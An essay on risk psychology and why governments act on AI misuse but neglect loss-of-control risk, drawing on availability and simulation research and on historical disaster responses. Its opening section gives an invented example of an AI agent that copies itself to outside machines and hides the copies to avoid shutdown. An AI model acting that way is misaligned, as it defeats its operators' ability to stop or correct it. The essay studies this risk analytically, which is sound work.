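# Risk perception and why officials neglect AI risks that have no precedent

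## What is to be explained, and the argument in outline

Of the many ways artificial intelligence can go wrong, two could, at the extreme, kill very large numbers of people. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Governments have acted sooner and more readily on misuse, especially where AI might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The psychology of risk offers one explanation. People, including officials, respond to dangers that they can remember or picture, that feel dreadful, that involve an enemy and that are expected soon. Loss of control has seemed to lack most of these features. Incidents with AI agents in 2026 have begun to test this explanation.

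Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a man with some laboratory training and a grudge tries to grow a dangerous virus. His cultures keep dying, and a chatbot helps him find out why. This is misuse, because the system does what its user wants and the harm comes from the user's purpose. In the second, a company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, the job of keeping its servers running. The engineers later decide to shut the agent down. A shutdown would leave the job undone, so the agent copies itself to machines outside the company and hides the copies. No one intended this or attacked the company, but switching off the original would no longer stop the agent.

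Some cases are mixed, since a criminal may release an agent that then goes far beyond what he intended. The distinction still matters for policy. A government can counter misuse by restricting access, screening customers and prosecuting offenders. When an AI system escapes its operators' control, there is no culprit to deter, so the government has to rely on testing before release, monitoring, and a working way to shut the system down.

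### The record to mid-2026

American policy on biological attack survived a change of president. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the White House science office to draw up a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA, on the grounds that AI could make such material easier to misuse. The office published the scheme in April 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the screening. In May 2025 he ordered a revision of the scheme, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that every institution with federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The plan also assigned a federal testing centre to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including cyberattack and biological weapons. Its proposal for controlling AI systems themselves was a research programme.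 Britain moved in the same direction in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and crime, and created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary exchange in which the government was asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the science department, replied on 5 March 2026. He accepted that AI models may pose novel risks by behaving in unforeseen ways, and noted that many experts take loss of control seriously. He pointed to the AI Security Institute's research on models' ability to evade human control, and to the Alignment Project, a consortium that distributes up to £27 million for research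 on keeping AI systems to human goals, but he named no coordinating mechanism. He added that the government would legislate where needed, but on the basis of evidence of serious gaps.

One written answer proves little, and there may be a mechanism the minister did not mention. Still, he answered a question about preparedness by talking about research. He also made legislation conditional on evidence, which is hard to provide for an unprecedented risk if evidence means past cases.

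The pattern has substantial exceptions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. This includes the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services when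 loss of control kills or injures someone. Biden's revoked order also included evasion of human control among the capabilities that defined the models companies had to report on.

European and Californian rules give loss of control much the same formal standing as biological attack, so officials have not ignored it. But measures against biological attack cover DNA suppliers and laboratories as well as AI companies, while on loss of control governments have mostly funded research and told developers to assess and disclose the risk. A psychological explanation has to account for this difference in action rather than for total neglect. It also has to explain why the people who wrote the European code and the Californian law addressed loss of control when they had no more precedent to remember than anyone else.

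### Three meanings of neglect

Some officials who neglect the risk of losing control of AI may not believe in it. Others may believe in it but rank it below other business. Still others may rank it high but do nothing, because acting has downsides, brings no reward or is beyond the powers of their office. These are different failings, here called disbelief, low priority and inaction, and evidence of one is not evidence of another. Narayan's answer, for instance, does not express disbelief but would fit either low priority or inaction.

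*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) provides some of the little direct evidence available. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Their findings include all three failings: disbelief, low priority and inaction. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and would strike those in charge of risk mitigation as "too far out". Another hoped to raise the subject with a general one day without looking like a "doomsday prepper". These remarks suggest disbelief, or at least a fear of seeming credulous. A former government researcher described low priority, likening lawmakers to single parents with three jobs who have no room for anything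 but the next thing. Nathan and Hyams concluded that such risks often lose priority "almost by accident", because policymakers' attention and time are overstretched. Their model for inaction is climate policy, where senior officials have long accepted the science but have not acted decisively on it.

The interviewees blamed institutions and international competition, and they identified no new individual obstacles. This fits poorly with a psychological explanation, though people are bad at noticing their own biases. The researchers also recruited a small sample through trusted contacts and referrals, and the interviews covered catastrophic risks in general, some years before AI agents were widely used.

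### The argument

Set out in steps, the psychological explanation runs as follows.

1. People judge how likely an event is by the cases they can remember or imagine.
2. Feeling, above all dread, drives the demand for protection.
3. Harm without an enemy behind it moves people less than harm that someone intends.
4. Preventing a distant harm earns an official little, because the benefit arrives after the next election or the end of the term.
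5. Officials share these tendencies, or answer to voters who do.
6. AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattack have the features that prompt action, and loss of control lacks them.

So officials act on bioterrorism and cyberattack and neglect loss of control.

The premises explain different kinds of neglect. Officials who remember few similar cases would not believe in the danger. If they do believe in it, they would still give it lower priority when it stirs little feeling and has no enemy behind it. The short political horizon in premise 4 requires no error of judgement, since an official may see the danger clearly and still gain nothing by acting.

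Premise 5 applies the experimental findings to government, and its two halves lead to different predictions. If officials share the public's tendencies, career civil servants and appointed regulators should neglect loss of control as much as elected politicians do. If officials only answer to voters, those who face no election should neglect it less. The European code, written by unelected experts, fits the second prediction, but California's elected legislature addressed loss of control nearly as fully.

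Premise 6 is the only one about AI, and it is less secure than it looks. Nobody has yet caused a mass epidemic with the help of AI. Officials remember the anthrax letters of 2001, natural pandemics and ordinary hacking, and the premise holds only if these are similar enough to the feared event that remembering them has the same effect as remembering the event itself. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that no other cause, such as real doubt about the size of the risk or the lack of any known remedy, would have produced the same record alone. Even a sound argument would only explain why officials neglect loss of control. They could still be right to neglect it if the risk were small enough.

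### Who has made it

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, made the general case that catastrophic risks are neglected in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), before anyone applied it to AI policy. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, Posner concentrated on four dangers: asteroid impact, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. He held that they get less attention than their severity warrants, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them. He dismissed the threat of super-intelligent machines because they would require decades of further scientific advance. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener later called a closely related pattern of neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons".

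Posner's list seems to conflict with premise 6. He gave bioterrorism as an example of neglect, three years after the anthrax letters, but in the argument about AI it is an example of a danger that readily prompts action. Both claims may hold, because Posner judged attention relative to the size of the danger, whereas the argument about AI concerns how much attention one danger gets relative to another. If so, having a remembered case and an enemy ensures a better response, but not necessarily an adequate one. Parson was persuaded that each of the four dangers deserved more effort, but thought Posner's general framework was thin and unevenly applied.

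Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, complained that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters of very low or unknown probability and enormous cost, such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with catastrophic risks*, he attributed the lack of precautions against that tsunami partly to limited terms of office, which lead politicians to discount unlikely disasters. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011), he argued that a politician who looks five years ahead will hesitate to spend much on preventing a catastrophe with an annual probability of 1 percent. The chance that it strikes within those five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent, so about nineteen times in twenty the politician would spend the money and no catastrophe would have occurred in that period even without the precaution.

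*Getting around to disaster prevention*, in Maclean's, quotes Posner on two further causes of delay: repairing the damage afterwards can seem a feasible alternative, and some risks have no objective probability. Loss of control plainly lacks such a probability, but this cannot fully explain neglect. Posner noted that the Army's engineers had put the annual probability of the New Orleans flood at 0.33 percent, or almost 10 percent over thirty years, and the city still flooded in 2005. He supports the argument with such cases and with reasoning about incentives, which do not establish what the officials believed.

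Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the dangers of AI, supplied more of the psychology in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He wrote for people who assess global risks rather than for officials. From experiments on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, he inferred that people may underrate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He also expected that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake", in which case the gravest dangers would not come from an enemy.

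In the passage most telling for AI, Yudkowsky recalls that when he first thought about future technologies, he worried about an engineered virus but not about AI, from which he expected the largest benefits. After working through the problems in detail, he worried more about AI than about the virus. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the pattern in premise 6. Yudkowsky was also wary of explaining people's judgements by their biases, because someone who learns about a bias can use it to accuse opponents. The claim that officials are biased can be abused in the same way unless someone has studied officials.

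Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, drafted an overview of relevant biases in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival. He dropped it after a prospective co-author worried that academic AI researchers would not know the cognitive science, and published it some years later. Critch chose effects that had replicated well, including optimism bias and the illusion of control, in which people expect more success than the odds warrant. He was concerned that a development team might fail to notice that its own system had become uncontrollable. If he is right, the people who would have to warn officials may be slow to see the danger themselves, but he makes no claim in the draft about how officials judge it.

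*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), a literature review by Davies and Roy-Stang of Carleton University in Ottawa, does consider officials. It covers twenty biases and suggests how each might distort decisions about AI. Policymakers who consider only the outcomes that come readily to mind may fail to plan for unprecedented ones. Hindsight bias, the sense that past events were predictable all along, may lead them to focus on harms that have already happened, such as discrimination by algorithms, rather than on catastrophes that have not. They may also overestimate how much control people have over AI systems, and so respond late to early losses of control.

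Loss of control could come about by many routes, each of them unlikely, and people tend to underestimate the combined chance. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Davies and Roy-Stang cite, participants chose between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 percent red, a chance of 0.9⁷ or 48 percent. The second was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷ or 52 percent. Participants consistently chose the first bet, although it was less likely to win.

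The marble experiment is evidence about how people judge combined chances. Davies and Roy-Stang did not test officials, so their claims about policymakers are arguments, which they word as possibilities. The mechanisms do not all lead to neglect. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that repeated headlines about extinction could make people fear AI more than the evidence warrants. They recommend field research to test remedies for these biases where decisions are made, including in government agencies that deal with AI.

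## Availability: judging a risk by remembered cases

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) supplied the basis for the argument's first premise in *Availability*. They argued that people use the availability heuristic to judge how common things are as well as how likely. To estimate the divorce rate in her town, a person might think through her acquaintances and notice how quickly she recalls divorced ones. She doesn't need to finish the search, because people can sense in advance how easily examples will come to mind. In one study, students had seven seconds to predict how many flowers, Russian novelists or other members of a category they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average predictions correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers students listed.

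The heuristic usually works well, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes cases easy or hard to recall.

Instead of relying on remembered cases, an official worried about dams could divide the number of past failures by the total years all dams have been in service. This is base-rate reasoning, and it gives a notorious collapse no more weight than an obscure one. People often neglect base rates even when they have the figures. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which participants read a sketch of a man from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group was 70 percent engineers and 30 percent lawyers, and others learned the reverse. The odds that the man was an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first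 condition, but participants gave essentially the same answers in both. They judged by how closely the man resembled an engineer, a different shortcut from availability.

An unprecedented risk has no past cases to remember or count. An official who reasons from base rates therefore has to count something else, such as near misses or failures of similar systems, and decide how similar a case must be to include it.

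### Letters, names and causes of death

In the best-known experiment in the 1973 paper, 152 students judged whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the students chose first place for most of the five. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers picked letters that break the general rule. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, so a student who knew only that most consonants are more common in first place would have made the same mistake.

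A second experiment avoids this problem. Students heard a list of 39 names, 19 belonging to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Those who tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Of the 99 students who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

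*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested the idea on real dangers. The researchers listed 41 causes of death in the United States and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people. Strokes killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents together, but only about a fifth of each group chose stroke. Most of the students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. In 184 days of the local newspaper, the researchers found 9.6 times as many reports of homicide as of suicide, although homicide killed 23 percent fewer people. They concluded that uneven exposure to the causes, and differences in how easy they were to remember or imagine, had distorted the judgements. Participants who were instructed to avoid the distortion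 could not correct it.

Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Students who were given the true figure for car accidents estimated an average of 379 deaths a year for botulism, which killed about two people, and about 10,700 for stroke, which killed 209,000. They even gave 88 for smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949. Part of this excess needs no special explanation, because a guess about a number near zero can hardly be too low. But it still complicates the argument about AI, because it suggests that people do not automatically dismiss a danger that never occurs, at least once a questionnaire has named it.

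*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested whether people fear whatever the news covers, a claim for which later writers often cited the 1978 study as proof. It combined the original data with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic causes of death more coverage than their frequency warranted, but only the American participants of the 1970s overestimated those causes relative to undramatic ones. The combined data were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's estimates than if it did. The number of deaths that people could recall among their relatives, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates, but media coverage did not.

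Media exposure therefore differs from availability. A reader can see a danger in the news every week and still set those stories aside when judging how common it is. If so, a run of alarming articles about AI would affect an official's estimate less than premise 1 might suggest. Pachur's result has two limits here. First, he studied estimates of frequency, and he allowed that coverage may still affect public concern and the political agenda, which matter at least as much to a government. Second, the causes of death on the list were mostly ones that people meet in ordinary life. Hardly anyone has a friend who died in a terrorist attack, so the news may be the only source of cases for dangers like that.

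### Ease or amount

The famous-names experiment did not settle whether people judged by how easily the famous names came to mind or by how many they recalled. If they went by the number recalled, the heuristic would be rather trivial, since everyone judges from what comes to mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested the two explanations against each other. They had 40 women at a German university describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then rate their assertiveness out of ten. The women found six examples easy to recall and twelve difficult. Those who gave twelve had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves lower, at 5.2 on average against 6.3. Women who described unassertive behaviour rated themselves as more assertive after twelve examples than after six. The effect narrowly missed the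 usual standard of statistical significance, but met it in a second experiment with 158 students.

In a third experiment, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) summarise, participants could blame distracting music for their difficulty in recalling examples. They then judged themselves by how many examples they had recalled, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* reports a failed replication with 661 participants. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), one project repeated twelve experiments on a large, nationally representative American sample, and only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. The same article notes that Weingarten and Hutchinson, in *Does Ease Mediate the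 Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled the published and unpublished studies and found a moderate effect, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Many of those studies were small, so the failed replications with large samples should be taken seriously.

This dispute matters little to the argument about unprecedented AI risks, because officials have no cases to recall, whether they judge a risk by the number of cases or by how easily cases come to mind. It matters more for misuse, where officials have a few cases to recall and the vividness of those cases might influence them more than the number.

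### Learning the odds by experience

The botulism example seems to show that people overrate rare dangers, whereas premise 1 requires that they underrate some. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues found a condition that distinguishes when people do each. They gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, pressed each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then chose one to play for real.

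In one choice, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, as if the rare large loss weighed heavily with them. Only 28 percent of those who had learned the odds by pressing the buttons took the certain loss.

Students in the second group typically pressed each button seven or eight times. The chance of seeing no loss in seven presses of the risky button is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, so nearly half of the students who stopped at seven would have had no sign that it could produce a loss. In 2006 Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that such unlucky samples accounted for most of the difference between the groups. In their view, the students reasoned sensibly from too few presses.

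An official's career is a small sample of the same kind. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, the chance that someone serves for thirty years without seeing it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. The other 26 percent see it at least once, and even one disaster in thirty years suggests an annual rate of 3.3 percent, more than three times the true rate. Anyone who judged by experience alone would therefore be either too relaxed or too alarmed. Colleagues have mostly lived through the same thirty years, so they cannot correct each other's errors by pooling what they have seen, and a whole government is likely to shift from complacency to alarm together.

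When a risk is unprecedented, no official has seen the event happen, whatever its true probability. An official who faces a 1 percent chance of it each year has had the same experience as one who faces a one-in-a-million chance.

The students in the experiment who read the odds tended to give rare events too much weight, but they read an exact probability, which nobody can supply for loss of control. Officials who read reports have heard that it could happen but not how likely it is, and neither half of the experiment tested people in that position. The experiment is therefore weak grounds for expecting a well-briefed government to overreact.

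### After the flood

Flood insurance offers evidence from outside the laboratory, because homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) tracked flood insurance across the United States from 1990 to 2007. In the year after a large regional flood, the number of policies in the communities it hit rose by about 9 percent. The number then fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years, although the chance of another flood had not changed. Gallagher found that the pattern best fitted people who learn from floods and then forget them, or who never knew about the earlier ones.

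Federal rules may explain part of the rise. They require many recipients of disaster aid to buy flood insurance, and Carolyn Kousky found in 2017 that such requirements contributed to the increase in policies after hurricanes. But they cannot account for everything Gallagher observed. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, so seeing a nearby flood on the news had some effect, though the increase was only about a third as large as in flooded communities.

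Remembered experience can also mislead people. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people responsible for property on flood plains in 1962 and called them "prisoners of their experience". These people saw no need to plan for a flood larger than the largest they had recently lived through. Kates attributed much of the difficulty of controlling floods to people's inability to imagine a flood unlike any that had occurred.

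### Why some tragedies teach nothing

Jonathan Wiener built a general theory of neglect on this limit of experience in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more and together they ruin it. For example, when a village overfishes its lake, the catch shrinks, the villagers see what they have done, and they can agree on quotas the next year. Wiener argues that societies often solve such problems because they live through them and learn to act together.

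Rare catastrophes allow no such learning, because the first may come only after centuries or may leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Wiener calls the psychological side of this the "unavailability heuristic", meaning that people neglect a danger because no case of it comes to mind. He names weak deterrence and numbness to mass death as other causes of neglect.

Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for acting early than uncertainty, which advocates of precaution usually cite. A government can tolerate uncertainty about a recurring danger because it can try something, watch what happens and correct it. It can't do this if the first catastrophe leaves no chance to try again. He also warns that precautions themselves need careful analysis, since measures against one catastrophe can bring on another.

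Wiener also predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public is often more worried after a memorable disaster. Experts can reason from how a system works, so they depend less on remembered cases. This could explain why the European code covers loss of control, but not why the Californian law does.

His theory applies to loss of control only in the extreme case. If AI systems first escape control in small ways and people recover, a society could learn from those cases, much as the villagers learn from a shrinking catch. How much it would learn depends on how governments use those precedents.

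### Three attacks and what followed

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Within weeks, Japan's parliament banned the production and possession of sarin. In 1996, the US Congress passed a law to train police, firefighters and medical crews in 120 cities for attacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

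The cult had already released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack. The gas killed several people, and the police spent months suspecting a local man who had reported the poisoning. Japan therefore had a precedent, but officials had misread it. A case can prompt precautions against a danger only if people recognise it as a case of that danger.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. Congress passed a bioterrorism act the following June, and in 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a programme to buy vaccines and treatments. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from under a billion dollars in 2001 to several billion a year.

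The third case is from computer security. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Until then the federal government had issued only voluntary guidance on pipeline cybersecurity. It imposed its first binding rules before the end of the month. In March 2022 Congress ordered the federal cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours.

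The speed and scale of these responses support premise 1. The letters killed five people, far fewer than influenza kills in an ordinary winter, but they made a much larger attack easy to imagine, and Congress spent billions to prevent one. This helps with the weak point in premise 6, that nobody has yet caused an epidemic with AI, because a small or partial precedent can be enough to make officials act on a much larger danger.

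But the cases do not isolate the effect of memory. The letters arrived within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, which had killed almost 3,000 people. Congress passed its 1996 law after the Oklahoma City bombing as well as the Tokyo attack, and the pipeline closed five months after Russian spies were found to have entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds. All three cases also had an enemy to blame, so premise 3 would predict much the same response. A better test would use a danger with many precedents and no enemy.

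### Pandemics

Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The first killed tens of millions of people, and the next two killed about a million or more each. Most governments were still not ready for a pandemic in 2020, so remembered cases are not enough to make governments prepare.

The United States and Britain had both planned for a pandemic before Covid-19. After an outbreak of bird flu, the American government committed about $6 billion to pandemic planning in 2005 and 2006, and Britain published a national strategy in 2011. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of 195 countries by American research institutes, placed the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, though it judged no country fully prepared. Both then had some of the heaviest death tolls among rich countries. The American government had distributed most of the protective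 masks in its stockpile in 2009 and never properly replaced them. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. Kates had seen the same thing on the flood plains, where people prepared for the flood they remembered.

Recency alone does not explain which countries were well prepared. The 2009 pandemic was the most recent and reached almost every country, so if recency were enough, almost every country should have been well prepared. But that pandemic was mild, and a later international estimate put its first-year deaths at between about 150,000 and 575,000 worldwide. It was easy to remember, but many people remembered it as a false alarm to which governments had overreacted.

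Vividness is a somewhat better explanation. It accounts for why the 2009 flu pandemic made so little impression, but not why the 1918 pandemic no longer frightened people. Few disasters have been worse, but by 2020 hardly anyone alive could remember it, and historians had long remarked on how little public memory it left. An official could read about it without ever having been frightened by it.

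National experience fits the evidence best. SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics the next year. MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from Covid-19, South Korea about nine hundred and the United States about 350,000. SARS and MERS were also the right kind of precedent for Covid-19, since a coronavirus causes each of the three diseases and the two earlier ones had spread through hospitals.

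Canada and New Zealand don't fit the pattern, and they show that painful experience at home was neither sufficient nor necessary for a good response. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which responded by founding a national public health agency. Yet the federal government threw out about two million expired masks from its stockpile in 2019 without replacing them, and more than 15,000 Canadians died of Covid-19 in 2020. New Zealand had one probable case of SARS and no deaths. It closed its borders early in 2020 and lost 25 people to Covid-19 that year, though it had the advantage of being a remote island country.

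Taiwan's advantage also lasted longer than memories of a disaster usually do. Covid-19 came seventeen years after SARS, almost twice as long as American homeowners took to forget a flood. The advantage probably lasted because Taiwan had used the experience to create a standing body with staff and powers, which kept working whether or not people were still afraid. Canada created an agency too, but let its supplies lapse. Premise 1 is better supported on when governments begin to act than on whether they keep acting. The lack of a remembered disaster may help explain why governments have been slow to act on loss of control, but the pandemic record gives little reason to think that one disaster would lead to lasting precautions, or to precautions against the right thing.

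## Risks made imaginable without a precedent

An official who cannot recall a past case may still be able to imagine a future one. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, treated recalling an example and constructing one as different mental acts that follow different rules. Suppose someone wonders whether American forces will intervene to secure the Saudi oilfields in the next ten years. She imagines events unfolding from the present and notices how easily they lead to an intervention. The more easily they do, the more likely an intervention seems to her. Kahneman and Tversky called this the simulation heuristic. People who use it judge likelihood by imaginability, the ease with which they can picture something that has not happened, instead of by remembered cases.

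Kahneman and Tversky inferred from one study that people imagining a different outcome readily remove something surprising from a story but rarely add something surprising to it. Students read about Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. Some read that Jones had taken an unusual route home, others that he had left work early. They then completed a sentence beginning "If only". In the unusual-route group, 33 students undid the accident by changing the route, compared with 8 in the other group. Nobody suggested that Jones might have reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, though that would also have saved him.

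They expected forecasts to follow the same habit. A scenario convinces people when each step seems the normal thing to happen next, and one weak step makes it less convincing than having many steps does. They predicted, without experiments to confirm it, that people would underrate events that come about slowly, without dramatic turning points. They also predicted that people would favour events with one good story over events that could happen in many unlikely ways, much as Bar-Hillel's participants misjudged the marble bets.

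If these predictions are right, loss of control is harder to imagine than bioterrorism. A story about bioterrorism can follow one man with a grudge and a flask, whose motive explains every step. A company could lose control of its AI systems in dozens of ways, some of them slow. For example, staff might hand over a few more decisions each month and gradually stop checking the results.

### What picturing an event does to its perceived odds

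In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough to shift their judgements. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's wins and losses showed no such effect.

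Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when someone tries to picture an event and can't in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012), a reprint of a 1985 paper. As Sunstein (2005) describes the experiment in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, students read that Hyposcenia-B, a disease the researchers had invented, was spreading on their campus. Some read that the symptoms were muscle aches, low energy and frequent severe headaches, while others read that they were an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague disorientation. The students imagined having the disease for three weeks, wrote down what they had imagined, and rated their chance of catching it on a ten-point scale.

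Students who imagined the disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it, while those who imagined it with obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to. The latter group apparently took the difficulty of imagining the illness as a sign that it would not happen, much as the women in Schwarz's experiment drew conclusions from the difficulty of recalling examples. A vague briefing on loss of control could therefore be worse than none, because an official who tries and fails to picture an AI system "evading oversight" may leave less worried than before.

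Wording can make an unlikely event easier to imagine. In the experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a murder case in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence and he claimed the match was a coincidence. The jurors gave his claim more weight when the wording made it easy to imagine other people who would also match.

Detail can also make an outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found in *The Unlikelihood Effect* that this may happen when people learn about the separate routes to the outcome, because each route is less likely than the outcome as a whole. A minister briefed on ten ways to lose control of an AI system may hear ten improbable stories, even though each extra route adds to the danger.

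Newer experiments cast doubt on whether picturing a danger reliably changes how people judge its risk. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) published their hypothesis before collecting data from 277 people in Norway. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant on holiday abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire nearby. A second group imagined that this had happened on a past holiday, a third thought about terrorism in general terms, and a fourth did no exercise. The four groups rated the risk of future attacks about equally.

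Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, turned from terrorism to floods and extreme temperatures because terrorism may already be so vivid that another mental picture adds nothing. In a pilot study, tourists who found the consequences of such events easier to imagine also rated the risk higher, with a correlation of 0.45. But in an experiment with 170 students, those who pictured personal episodes and those who thought about the same dangers in the abstract again gave similar ratings. The students found floods and extreme temperatures equally easy to imagine, so the experiment could not show whether the effect depends on how hard a danger is to imagine.

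The causation behind the pilot study's correlation could run the other way, since people who already worry about floods have more practice in imagining them. On the other hand, Bø and Wolff asked how "risky" an event was, which mixes its likelihood with its severity, while Carroll and Sherman asked about likelihood. Bø and Wolff's samples may also have been too small to detect a small effect. Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Risks, real and imagined*, discuss a study with the opposite result: older adults who imagined a personal case of Covid-19 transmission, such as a dinner guest who starts to cough, perceived a greater risk and sought more information about it. Imagining a danger can evidently change how people judge it, but it is not a reliable way to change an official's mind.

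### Three presidents and three stories

The journalist Fred Kaplan opens *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwar, with Ronald Reagan watching *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, at a meeting on nuclear weapons, Reagan retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking officer, whether such a thing could happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications, which Kaplan traces to that question.

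Specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983 the public also learned that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. The film probably prompted the president to ask a question that his experts had been waiting to answer. A directive might well have come without it, but perhaps later.

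*WarGames* also shows a loss of control. Once the computer has started its game, it tries to launch real missiles, and the generals dare not unplug it because the missile silos would register the loss of contact as an attack and fire. Reagan saw both dangers in the film, but his directive dealt only with intruders. Intrusion was the danger with a culprit, though it was also the one for which experts had a remedy.

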